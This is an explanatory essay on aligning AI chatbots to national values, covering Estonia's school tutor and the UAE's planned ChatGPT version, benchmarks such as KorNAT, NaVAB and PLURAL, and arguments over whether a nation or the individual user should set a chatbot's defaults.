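# Whose values count when AI is aligned to a nation rather than to individuals

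## What it means to align an AI system to a nation

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as some person or group intends, within limits they accept. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. Developers have mostly relied on their own principles and the current user's wishes, but in the last few years governments have begun to ask for systems that fit their countries. National alignment means shaping an AI system's behavior to fit the values attributed to one country. Existing examples range from a study aid for Estonian teenagers to a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

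### How a model gets its defaults

Most of the systems at issue are chatbots built on large language models. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model learns languages, facts and a wide range of opinions from this, but not a consistent way of responding. Given the opening lines, it will continue either a sermon against same-sex marriage or a wedding speech for two grooms. The developer makes its behavior more consistent in a later stage called post-training, using examples of good answers, ratings of better and worse ones, or written principles. In this stage the model learns which requests to refuse and how to handle contested subjects.

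Whoever deploys the model can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. A school might use one to have the model treat every user as a fifteen-year-old student. The user's own request comes last. A default is what the system does when nobody has asked for anything different, and a nationally aligned system has a national default. Every system must have a default. Even declining to take sides on same-sex marriage is one, and it is controversial in some countries.

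A government that wants a different default can therefore change the system prompt, post-train an existing model, or train a new one from scratch. Changing the system prompt costs almost nothing, and anyone with the right access can do it in an afternoon. Post-training takes more effort, but its effects are harder for users to undo through conversation. Training from scratch gives the most control over what goes into the model, but few countries can afford it.

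### Adapting a model or building one

Localization is the adaptation of an existing model to a country's language, law or norms. A sovereign model is one that a state builds or controls under its own authority, usually for its own public. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models (the most capable of their day), so the rest do better to adapt the best one available. OpenAI sells this adaptation and so has a commercial interest in the argument. However, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) also judge that building at home is too costly and difficult for most countries that want frontier performance, in a Stanford University market survey titled *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

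Localization happens mainly in post-training. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that OpenAI adjusts its finished models for local markets because retraining them would cost too much. To improve a model's handling of a local dialect, for instance, its engineers make small changes that draw better on samples of the dialect already in the training data.

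Some countries pursue both routes. The UAE had its own model, Falcon, from a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, years before its talks with OpenAI. In its coverage of that effort, The National (2023), an Emirati newspaper, noted that only about 1 percent of online content is in Arabic, though more than 400 million people speak the language. The Indian company Sarvam trains models primarily on Indian data and promises to process users' speech on Indian servers under Indian law. Estonia looked for a European model before it turned to American ones. Riin Saadjärv, head of education technology at the education ministry, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that none was available, and that the French company Mistral could not yet offer what Estonia wanted.

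People use "sovereign AI" for all of these arrangements, which has made the phrase hard to use precisely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Paris in 2023 that every country needed to build its own. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. This is less demanding than self-sufficiency, which Belli regards as out of reach for most states. OpenAI uses the term for something less demanding still, AI that governments can build together with the company. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such national partnerships in June 2026 and concluded that OpenAI sells access rather than ownership. A partner country can run the model in local data centers and have it adapted, but it cannot inspect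 or modify the underlying system. It also cannot hold the company to its plans, and OpenAI shelved a large British data center project on its own.

These definitions all concern control, which is a poor guide to whose values a model expresses. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that divided the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2025. Chupilkin told each model not to assume that it represented any country and to reply only with "support", "abstain" or "oppose". Chupilkin then placed models and states on a single scale, using a statistical method that gives most weight to the resolutions that best separate governments.

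For the years since 2001, all four models sat farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council, although three of the four came from American companies. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, sat closest to France. The sharpest contrast was on the 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported. OpenAI's GPT-5 supported 96.1 percent of these and DeepSeek 36.1 percent. Each model answered each resolution only once, under one prompt, and GPT-5 supported nearly every resolution, so the exact positions deserve little weight. These limitations do less to explain why a developer's nationality predicted the positions so poorly. A state that wants a model with its own values will have to instill them deliberately, even if it builds the model itself.

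### Three things "the nation's values" can mean

A nation's values can mean what its population believes, what its state wants said, or what its law requires. Projects that promise to respect a country's values seldom distinguish these meanings, and in easy cases the distinction makes no difference. If nearly everyone in a country speaks Estonian, the ministry wants Estonian in schools, and statute makes it the official language, all three meanings lead to the same chatbot.

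Same-sex marriage is a hard case. Suppose 60 percent of adults in a country tell pollsters that marriage should be between a man and a woman, but the country's highest court has opened marriage to same-sex couples. The government dislikes the ruling, has an election coming, and would prefer that public services avoid the subject. A woman in this country asks a chatbot whether her brother should be able to marry his boyfriend.

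If the builders aligned the chatbot to popular belief, it might present marriage between a man and a woman as the normal view or, more carefully, tell her that most of her compatriots hold that view and four in ten do not. If they aligned it to the official line, it would speak warmly about families and say no more. If they aligned it to the law, it would tell her that her brother can marry, and perhaps where to register. Somebody could defend each of these answers as the country's own. The reverse case is just as easy to imagine, with a legal ban, a tolerant young public, and a government that says little because it wants to attract foreign investors.

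Marriage law and speech law affect a chatbot's answers differently. Marriage law determines who may marry, not what anyone should think about it, so a chatbot that follows marriage law alone has no basis for answering the "should" in the sister's question. Speech law can govern the conversation itself. Albergotti gives the example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates local law. Even if the same government wrote the statute, this reply is very different from the official line, because the user learns that a rule has blocked the answer, which they wouldn't learn from a chatbot that simply repeated the government's opinion.

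A nation's official line can also be ambiguous, because its votes may not match its declared principles. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. All four models in Chupilkin's study supported it. Chupilkin suggests, though the study does not test this directly, that models absorb the principles that fill their training texts, while governments also consider strategy and legal consequences when they vote. Anyone aligning a model to the American official line would first have to decide whether to use the country's declared principles or its votes.

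A government's official line can also reach a chatbot without a contract. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders around the world. If that finding holds up, some states already get part of what they want said or left unsaid from systems that nobody adapted for them.

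### Estonia's schools and the UAE's government

The Estonian project belongs to a national programme called AI Leap, which began in 2025. Apolitical, a platform for public servants, lists its three parts as a learning application for students, training for teachers, and a study of whether these work. OpenAI developed the application with researchers from the University of Tartu; the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit, also credits Tallinn University and Stanford. The application runs on a ChatGPT model but behaves as a Socratic tutor. When a student wants an essay on the Greek gods, it asks questions and prompts reflection instead of writing the essay, as ordinary ChatGPT would. OpenAI says the pilot incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* adds that the programme works with the Estonian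 Language Institute on the models' language and cultural accuracy, a substantial task for a language with only about a million speakers.

The project has grown since. ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the pilot had nearly 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades and used a Socratic version of Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. According to Euronews (2025), the original plan was to add vocational schools and a further 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers from September 2026. In November 2026 Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education systems, reported that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education that school year.

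Very little of this involves contested beliefs. The tutor is Estonian in its language, its curriculum and the official view that students should work for their answers. Even this mild view probably conflicts with what a student with an essay due in the morning wants, though the student can presumably get around it easily by opening the ordinary ChatGPT in another tab. On same-sex marriage, a tutor of this kind would probably ask the students for their own views, but somebody would still have chosen the follow-up questions and the facts behind them.

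The version for the UAE raises harder problems. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a ChatGPT tuned to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's use. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is one source's account of a client's hopes, given while the parties were still settling the details. The hope is plausible, though, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. It is less certain how far OpenAI would go along, since its published rules for ChatGPT let localization change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

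For the Emirati public, OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT, restrict it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when that happened. Officials would use a separate OpenAI chatbot that follows the official line, if Semafor's source is right, and everyone else would use one restricted by law, but neither design starts with finding out what people in the UAE believe.

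The status of the government version is unclear. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, reports that OpenAI and Abu Dhabi bodies signed four agreements on November 2, 2026. They cover the state oil company, investment analysis at the sovereign investor Mubadala, compliance checks by government officials, and a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. The account doesn't mention a ChatGPT tuned to Emirati politics or speech rules, and neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced a launch. This is weak evidence that the project has stalled, because a tool for civil servants can go into service without a press release and the five-year deal is broad enough to cover such a tool.

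The agreement on compliance checks comes close to alignment with the law alone. Abu Dhabi has turned a defined set of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and the systems help officials check applications for permits and certificates against them. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first pilot deals with food imports. The question of whether a shipment of cheese complies with a rule will usually have a right answer, unlike the sister's question about her brother.

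### The nation and the user

The obvious alternative is to align the system to its user. A chatbot built this way bases its answers on the user's requests, chosen settings, and whatever it has retained from earlier conversations. The sister in the imagined country could tell it that she is devout and wants to think the matter through within her faith, while her brother could say that he is planning a wedding and doesn't want to hear any more of the debate. They would have quite different conversations about the same marriage, whether or not the rest of the country agreed with them.

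National alignment gives different users the same default answers. This need not be oppressive, since users can ask for something else, and an Estonian student who can check another source in a second browser tab loses very little. The default becomes a serious problem when people cannot change the answer, do not know that another answer exists, or have to use the system to deal with the state. An official's AI assistant that reflects a ruler's views also affects people who never use it, because they live with the decisions it informs.

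Some groups within a nation, including regions, religious communities, linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples, have a claim to answer some questions for themselves. Some of them have their own courts, schools or family law. Such a community might want a chatbot that departs from the national default on marriage, and some of its members might want one that departs from the community's view. An override is a recognized power of a region, a community or a person to replace the national default for themselves. A rights floor is the set of protections that neither the national default nor any override may remove. Whether a country's AI systems should have overrides or a rights floor, and how high the floor should be, depends on whose answer the system should give when the country's differs from a person's or a community's, and on who has the authority to decide. The Estonian and Emirati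 projects have so far left ministries and a company to settle this between them.

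## How a nation's values are measured, and what the measurement leaves out

Governments can publish their positions and laws, but nobody keeps a record of what a population believes. Anyone who wants a national default to follow popular belief therefore has to ask people or use a proxy. Researchers working on language models have tried a purpose-built survey, a collection of news articles, and an existing international survey that they converted into training examples. Each method produces a single description of a country and leaves out some of its people, though not always at the same step.

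### A survey of Koreans

In *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "national alignment" for how well a language model fits a country, in their case South Korea. The term covers both common knowledge, which they tested with 6,000 questions from school textbooks and exam guides, and social values, meaning citizens' collective views on issues critical to their society. To test social values, they first had to find out what Koreans thought about these issues.

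The researchers extracted 1,644 keywords from a year of Korean news, August 2022 to July 2023, and from monthly reports on social conflict. They had GPT-3.5 draft survey questions about these keywords. Thirty-four people revised the drafts, and seven of the most careful checked the results, which left about 4,000 questions. The researchers then surveyed 6,174 Korean adults online, with an average of 219 people answering each question. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To catch careless respondents, the survey included some questions with obvious answers and others that reworded an earlier question.

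Online samples rarely match the population of the country they come from. People aged 60 and over made up about 20 percent of South Korea's population but only 11 percent of the respondents, so Lee and colleagues gave older respondents' answers extra weight. They also weighted answers by gender, education, region and income, but not by religion or ethnicity.

The model chooses one of the five answers to each question. Its score on that question is the weighted share of Koreans who chose the same answer, and its overall score is the average across all the questions. If 45 percent of people chose "agree" and 5 percent chose "strongly disagree," for example, a model would score 0.45 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second.

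A model gets the highest possible score by picking the most popular answer every time. Lee and colleagues calculated that score as 0.450, which means that 55 percent of respondents chose a different answer on an average question. Some of them differed only in strength of feeling, since "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers. When the researchers merged the five answers into disagree, neutral and agree, the maximum rose to 0.626, which they describe as moderate agreement. On an average question, 37 percent of respondents still did not choose the most popular answer.

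The corrections also made the country look a little more united. Without them, the ceiling was 0.421. The respondents may have been more divided than the population, but heavy weights can also exaggerate agreement by giving a few people a lot of influence over the result.

This score rewards matching the largest group more than representing the whole population accurately. Suppose a model gave each answer to the imaginary question exactly as often as Koreans do, agreeing 45 percent of the time, staying neutral 25 percent of the time, and so on. Its expected score would be 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.30. A model that always said "agree" would score 0.45, although it would never express what the other 55 percent think. A developer who trained toward this score would therefore have an incentive to remove variety from the model's answers.

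Lee and colleagues saw part of this problem and offered another version of the score, which treats "neutral" as the only right answer when neither side has more than half of the respondents. This changed the ranking of the seven models they tested. On the original score, Google's PaLM-2 came first with 0.331, and HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, got 0.253. On the version that favors neutrality, HyperCLOVA X came first with 0.414 and was the only model to beat the 0.388 that a model would get by always answering "neutral". HyperCLOVA X also scored highest on knowledge of Korea. These models are long out of date, but developers still have to decide how a national default should answer when the nation is split, and which model counts as the most "Korean" depends on that decision.

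There is some evidence that the score tracks what Koreans want. Lee and colleagues showed people answers from PaLM-2 and Llama-2, the best and worst models after the answers were merged. On 94 of 100 questions, most respondents preferred PaLM-2. But part of the score has little to do with Korea. GPT-4 scored 0.260 with ordinary instructions and 0.332 when asked how a Korean would respond. Asking how an American would respond also raised its Korean score, to 0.309.

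### Values taken from the news

Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*, took national values from news media instead of questionnaires. Their benchmark, NaVAB, covers China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They argue that questionnaires contain too few statements and miss local topics that governments and people care about, whereas news is plentiful and influences what people value.

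Shi and colleagues' Chinese sources include the People's Daily, the foreign ministry's website and Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. CNN and the New York Times represent the United States, and the BBC represents the United Kingdom. They call all of these official media, but the two American outlets are private companies that don't speak for the government. The Chinese data therefore come close to the state's official line, while the American data reflect what two newsrooms chose to publish, and neither measures what the population believes.

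Some of the material is also old or from mixed sources. The New York Times articles date from 2000 to 2007, when at most one American state let same-sex couples marry. The CNN articles come from a research collection that also contains articles from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. The German articles come from a set called German-PD-Newspapers, and if "PD" stands for public domain, as it usually does, many of them are probably decades old.

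To turn articles into values, Shi and colleagues first used software to group the articles by topic. GPT-4 then picked out the topics that touch on values and extracted statements from the articles, such as ethical claims and policy positions. Statements from the same country sometimes contradicted each other, which the researchers considered inconsistent with "the expectation of value coherence". They addressed this with a step called Conflict Reduction, which links articles that share a topic, a location or a group of people, searches the resulting network for contradictions, and deletes the statements that deviate significantly from the dominant stance. The program then recalculates the dominant stance and repeats the process for five rounds.

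GPT-4 turned each surviving statement into a question with two possible answers, the statement and its reverse. A model scores well if it chooses the original. Suppose a country's news contained 600 statements in favor of legal abortion and 400 against. Lee and colleagues' scoring would give a model 0.6 for choosing the position in favor and 0.4 for choosing the position against. If Shi and colleagues' filter worked as intended, it would delete the 400 statements against, and any model that chose that position would be marked wrong.

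To check that no contradictions remained, the researchers had three volunteers per country compare 100 statements with one selected statement. About 1 percent of the statements agreed with it, none contradicted it, and the rest were about something else. With so few statements on the same subject, the volunteers could hardly have found a contradiction. In the published example, the selected statement is that a Minnesota congresswoman wants to restrict abortion. It describes one politician's position on a subject that has divided Americans for decades.

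Shi and colleagues present higher scores as evidence that the filter works. A small Llama model preferred the original statement 49.8 percent of the time on the filtered American quotations and 48.1 percent on the unfiltered ones. Both scores appear to come from the same untrained model, so the improvement came from changing the test. Both are also close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Training on the filtered statements did change the model, most of all on the Chinese outlets' own statements, where its score rose from 52.3 to 61.8 percent.

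The study also found that models fit the views of people quoted in the news about as well as the views of the outlets themselves. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that a country's individuals and official media largely share the same values. However, editors decide whom to quote, and the filter had already removed the statements that departed most from the dominant stance. The researchers acknowledge that media sources may not capture the diverse perspectives of a country's people.

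### A hundred people per country

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) went back to people's own answers, taking them from the existing Integrated Values Survey. The survey combines two long-running social science projects and has responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues kept the questions about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped those about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and those about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services.

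Language models then converted the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into roughly 500,000 training examples. Each example has a request for advice, a preferred response that fits the respondent's answers, and a response that doesn't. For a respondent who puts family far above work, the request might be about whether to accept a promotion in another city, with one response in favor of staying and one in favor of going. The conversion does not screen the values, so if a respondent thought that bribery could be justified, or that men had more right to a job than women, the preferred response argues for that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide how to handle such examples, so any rights floor would have to be added later.

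The sample size of 100 people comes from a simulation that drew samples of different sizes 10,000 times per country. A sample of 100 was enough to match a country's mix of sex, age and education closely in 99 percent of draws. The sample has to match only these characteristics, so it may contain too many or too few members of a religion, a language group or an Indigenous people, and nothing in the procedure would correct this.

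A community that makes up 2 percent of the population, which in India is more than 20 million people, will have two members on average in such a sample of 100. If membership is unrelated to sex, age and education, the chance that the sample includes no members is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 percent, and the chance that it includes at most one is about 40 percent. A community of half a percent will be missing from most such samples. Even two members are too few to show what their community disagrees about. If both happen to be elderly and devout, the dataset will represent the whole community as elderly and devout.

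The people who do get into the sample keep their differences at first. Agarwal and colleagues compared how far apart respondents in the same country were before and after the conversion, and found nearly the same spread. The differences matter less in the next step, where the researchers train one model per country on everybody's examples together and judge it by how close it comes to the country's average. (Training can also amplify the majority's view beyond its share in the data, a problem for the section on erasure.)

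The averages come from GLOBE, a study that rated societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. It surveyed about 17,300 middle managers, who may not think like farmers or nurses in the same country. Training brought the models closer to these averages in all five countries tested, reducing the error by between 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India. In a blind comparison, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's response over the untrained one's about two-thirds of the time, although the result for Brazil alone could have been chance. They judged which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country, so people who reject those values could still truthfully choose the response that reflects them.

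Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the country average is only one possible target, and that a model which defaults to it risks stereotyping. The trained models also preserved only about 18 percent of the variation between the real countries, so the "Indian" and "Japanese" models resembled each other far more than India resembles Japan. A different training method preserved 30 percent.

### How much a country tells us about a person

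All this effort makes more sense if we can learn a lot about people from knowing their country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), at Ghent University, examined a closely related question in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used European Social Survey data from 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer.

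They then scored every respondent's agreement with every model. For each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the distance is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A person's overall score is the average across the questions.

Some groups agreed with the models more than others did. The gap between women and men was only 0.0095. The gap between people who live comfortably on their household income and those who find it very difficult was 0.0385. Religion had the widest gap of any social trait, at 0.051, with Protestants agreeing most and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians least. But the gap between Sweden, which agreed most of any country, and Bulgaria, which agreed least, was larger than any of these, at 0.0896.

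Bulgaria and Sweden also differ in income, education and religion, and these social traits might have explained the gap between countries. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix, and the differences between countries barely changed.

They also measured how well these facts predict an individual's agreement with a model. The measure is the share of variation "explained", where 0 percent means a fact is useless for prediction and 100 percent means it predicts perfectly. Country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent, depending on the model, which was about as much as, or more than, 15 social traits combined, including age, gender, education, occupation and religion. Country and traits together explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent, leaving most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

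These figures measure how closely people agree with models, not what those people value. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point question, one person answers 2 and another answers 4. Both people score 0.8, although they are on opposite sides of the question. A deeply divided country could therefore have nearly identical scores throughout. The gap between Bulgaria and Sweden means that the models answer more like Swedes, but it doesn't measure how far apart Bulgarians and Swedes are. Nor do the figures show that country accounts for a quarter of a person's values.

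The choice of questions also affected the result. For 21 of them, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, respondents read a short description of a person, such as someone who wants to be rich or who follows family customs, and rated how much they resembled that person. For most of the models, country explained a much smaller share on these questions than on the full survey, which also covers practical and political matters such as adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and European unification. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers on those matters may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media. People who care equally about tradition can still disagree about adoption, and chatbot users are more likely to ask about adoption than about tradition.

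"Values" can also mean preferences for certain qualities in a model's answers, such as fluency, creativity and factual accuracy. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured these preferences among users from 74 countries and regions, and found gaps between models that overall scores had hidden. A model could satisfy a country's users on all of these qualities and still be wrong about the country's views on marriage.

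In the Ghent study, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because at least one model never gave a usable answer. One was about where respondents place themselves between left and right, and another was about how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. More respondents had declined to answer these two than any others, so the comparison lost some of the most sensitive subjects. The survey's categories are also coarse. It records whether people feel part of their country's ethnic majority, and people who don't feel this way agreed with the models less than average. A Roma respondent in Bulgaria and a Sámi respondent in Norway might both answer "no", even if their values have little in common.

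### Groups within Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, both singly and in pairs. This gave them 98 subgroups, such as Malay Muslims or women aged 25 to 34. They recorded each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

All the subgroups shared the same most common answer on only 49 of the questions. Questions about religion divided them most, and questions about social trust least. For example, women over 35 most often said they worried very much about a war involving Singapore, while men of every age most often said they did not worry much. A single answer for Singapore would leave out one group's view.

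Tan and colleagues then told language models to answer as a typical member of a subgroup. GPT-4.1, the best of the untrained models, gave the subgroup's most common answer 57.4 percent of the time. The models did better with Chinese, younger, male and Christian identities than with Malay, Indian and older ones. All of them were told which group to represent, but a deployed system would have to ask users about their community or infer it.

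Next, the researchers trained seven small models on the answers of 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The worst-served group's accuracy was 24 percent below the best-served group's before training and about 18 percent below it afterwards.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between missing by one point on a ten-point scale and missing by six. Measured by the size of the misses, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened after training, even though the training set had the same number of examples for every subgroup. The best-served group's error was 28 percent smaller than the worst-served group's before training and about 34 percent smaller afterward. Errors shrank for Malays and Indians too, but Malays aged 55 to 64, who started with the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 age and ethnicity groups, gained the least.

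Tan and colleagues excluded any group with fewer than 30 respondents, so they did not measure gains or losses for the survey's 10 Eurasians, 6 Caucasians and 21 people of other ethnicities as separate groups. Their answers still counted toward larger groups, such as women or Buddhists, but no model learned to answer as a Eurasian. Combining traits produced more groups below the threshold, including 15 Indian Protestants, 14 Indian Catholics and 8 Chinese Muslims.

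The rule has a good statistical reason, since with 10 respondents, one person's bad mood can change the most common answer. But it also means that a small community is included only if the survey is large enough, and few are. The table shows how many members of a small community to expect in each of these samples if they respond at the same rate as everyone else.

| Sample | Respondents | Expected from a 2% community | Expected from a 0.5% community |
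|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, per country | 100 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, average per question | 219 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated Values Survey, typical minimum per country | 1,200 | 24 | 6 |
| Tan and colleagues, Singapore | 2,012 | 40 | 10 |

Only the Singapore survey would be likely to find 30 members of a community that makes up 2 percent of the population. Finding 30 members of a half-percent community would take about 6,000 respondents. A cheaper solution is to recruit extra members of small groups and then reduce their weight in the national total. Lee and colleagues did something similar for age and gender, collecting about 22 answers per question from every combination of the two. They could have done the same for religious or ethnic minorities, though it would have taken more money and recruitment time.

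Tan and colleagues acknowledge that recording only a subgroup's most common answer may silence people within it who disagree. Larger samples would not solve this problem. A secular Malay who appears in the data as a typical Malay Muslim has the same complaint as a Korean who disagrees with the answer recorded for Korea.

### The dispute over national culture

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large datasets, the broadest covering 67 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refuted strong claims about the power of culture. They reported that most of the variation is between people in the same country.

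Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, which objects to researchers using "country" and "culture" interchangeably. They combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. An earlier reanalysis of Hofstede's own data by Gerhart and Fang, cited in *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture*, also found that country explained only a small percentage of the differences between individuals.

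Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country* quotes Taras making a stronger claim, that income predicts someone's cultural values fairly accurately, while nationality probably leads to a wrong prediction. The Ghent results appear to conflict with this, since the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden was more than twice the gap between people who find their income comfortable and those who struggle on it. The results can't refute the claim, though, because they measure agreement with models.

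*On "nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) defends the opposing view, that nations are powerful cultural units around which individuals organize. In Wightman and colleagues' summary of the case, the nation has a stronger influence than demographic differences within it or religions that cross its borders. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the same work when they ask evaluators what is typical of their country. In this view, people naturally deviate from the national center, and this doesn't show that the center doesn't exist.

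Much of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions about similar data. Suppose two countries of equal size each have answers to a question that follow a bell curve, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely people within a country typically differ from its average.) Then 80 percent of the total variation is within the countries, as in Taras and colleagues' finding. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the difference between the averages would be obvious. But if we picked one person at random from each country, the one from the lower-scoring country would have the higher score about a quarter of the time.

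Small differences also add up over many questions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a respondent came from, using all of that person's answers about values. It was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that countries have recognizable patterns of values, as Akaliyski and colleagues maintain. It doesn't show that we can predict a person's answer on any one subject from their country.

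A national default has to work backwards in this way, using a user's country to answer a single question, often when the system knows little else about the user. A statistician comparing nations can treat people who differ from the average as ordinary variation, but for a chatbot's developer they are users. On a question that divides people as much as the average question in the Korean survey, they are most of the users.

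## The arguments for the nation and for the individual

A national default can be legitimate even if most of its users disagree with it, since most people also live under laws they would have written differently. Its defenders can say that its legitimacy depends on who had the right to choose it. Defenders of alignment to the user think only the user has that right.

### A default that citizens can hold to account

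The simplest argument for the nation has three premises:

1. A system that many people share needs a default that they share.
2. The people whom the default affects should be able to hold its authors to account.
3. The state is the body that they can hold to account.

If all three are true, the state should set the default.

Some default is unavoidable, but it needn't be national. A company can use one default worldwide, a school can choose its own, and a chatbot can open a contested subject by asking what the user wants to know. The case for a shared default is strongest when the state uses the system. If a ministry's assistant helps officials decide on benefit claims, two applicants in the same position should get the same treatment, and neither can take the claim elsewhere. A woman who asks a chatbot about her brother's marriage has no comparable reason to want her neighbor to get the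 same answer.

The demand for accountability is harder to reject. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two reasons for letting affected people decide what an AI system should do. Their involvement might produce better outcomes, and it might prevent the system's makers from exercising authority that nobody gave them. Ethics experts can't easily take the public's place, because they are uncertain about what is right and how to settle it.

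A democratic state does well by this standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that members of the public can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, but few of the methods developers use give them a meaningful part in alignment. A user who dislikes a company's default can only complain or leave.

However, a state can provide accountability without choosing the values itself. Unelected public health officials and car designers make morally contested decisions about safety. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, suggest that people have good reason to accept such decisions when democratic institutions oversee them indirectly and the decision-makers can give reasons that others can contest. A parliament could regulate a chatbot's defaults without designing them, as it can with car brakes.

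A state can also present an AI system as its own while barely controlling it. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that the companies now selling "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms. They compare these sales to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in the producing countries. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil came from the host country and the AI comes from the seller. Still, Meinhardt and colleagues found that OpenAI's partners cannot inspect the models they rent, and a ministry in that position can't explain much about its model to voters.

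### Belonging, and the complaint about foreign companies

Another argument for the nation starts from belonging. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz describe "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes much of their members' lives and whose membership does not have to be earned. Because people identify with such a group, its decline or humiliation hurts them too. They argue that its members are the best judges of what it needs, so they should be able to decide whether it governs itself. David Miller argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that a shared nationality also creates the trust citizens need to deliberate together and make sacrifices for each other. On this view, a nation has a strong interest in controlling a chatbot that teaches its children and describes its history.

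Many people complain that the alternative to national alignment is a foreign company's values. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, quotes Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral, who told the New York Times that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French values differ from American ones in subtle but important ways. Mensch's company sells competing models, but the complaint has substance, because French voters did not choose the people who shape the American ones. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, wrote that most alignment had relied on feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines set by a few developers.

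Self-determination is a better argument for national control over a curriculum than for national control over facts. Yew and colleagues report that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government rejects that description, and the answer spurred efforts to build Korean models. Koreans can reasonably want a model that explains their side of this history well. But Japan does claim the islets, and a model that left this out would make it harder for Korean users to understand their own government's position.

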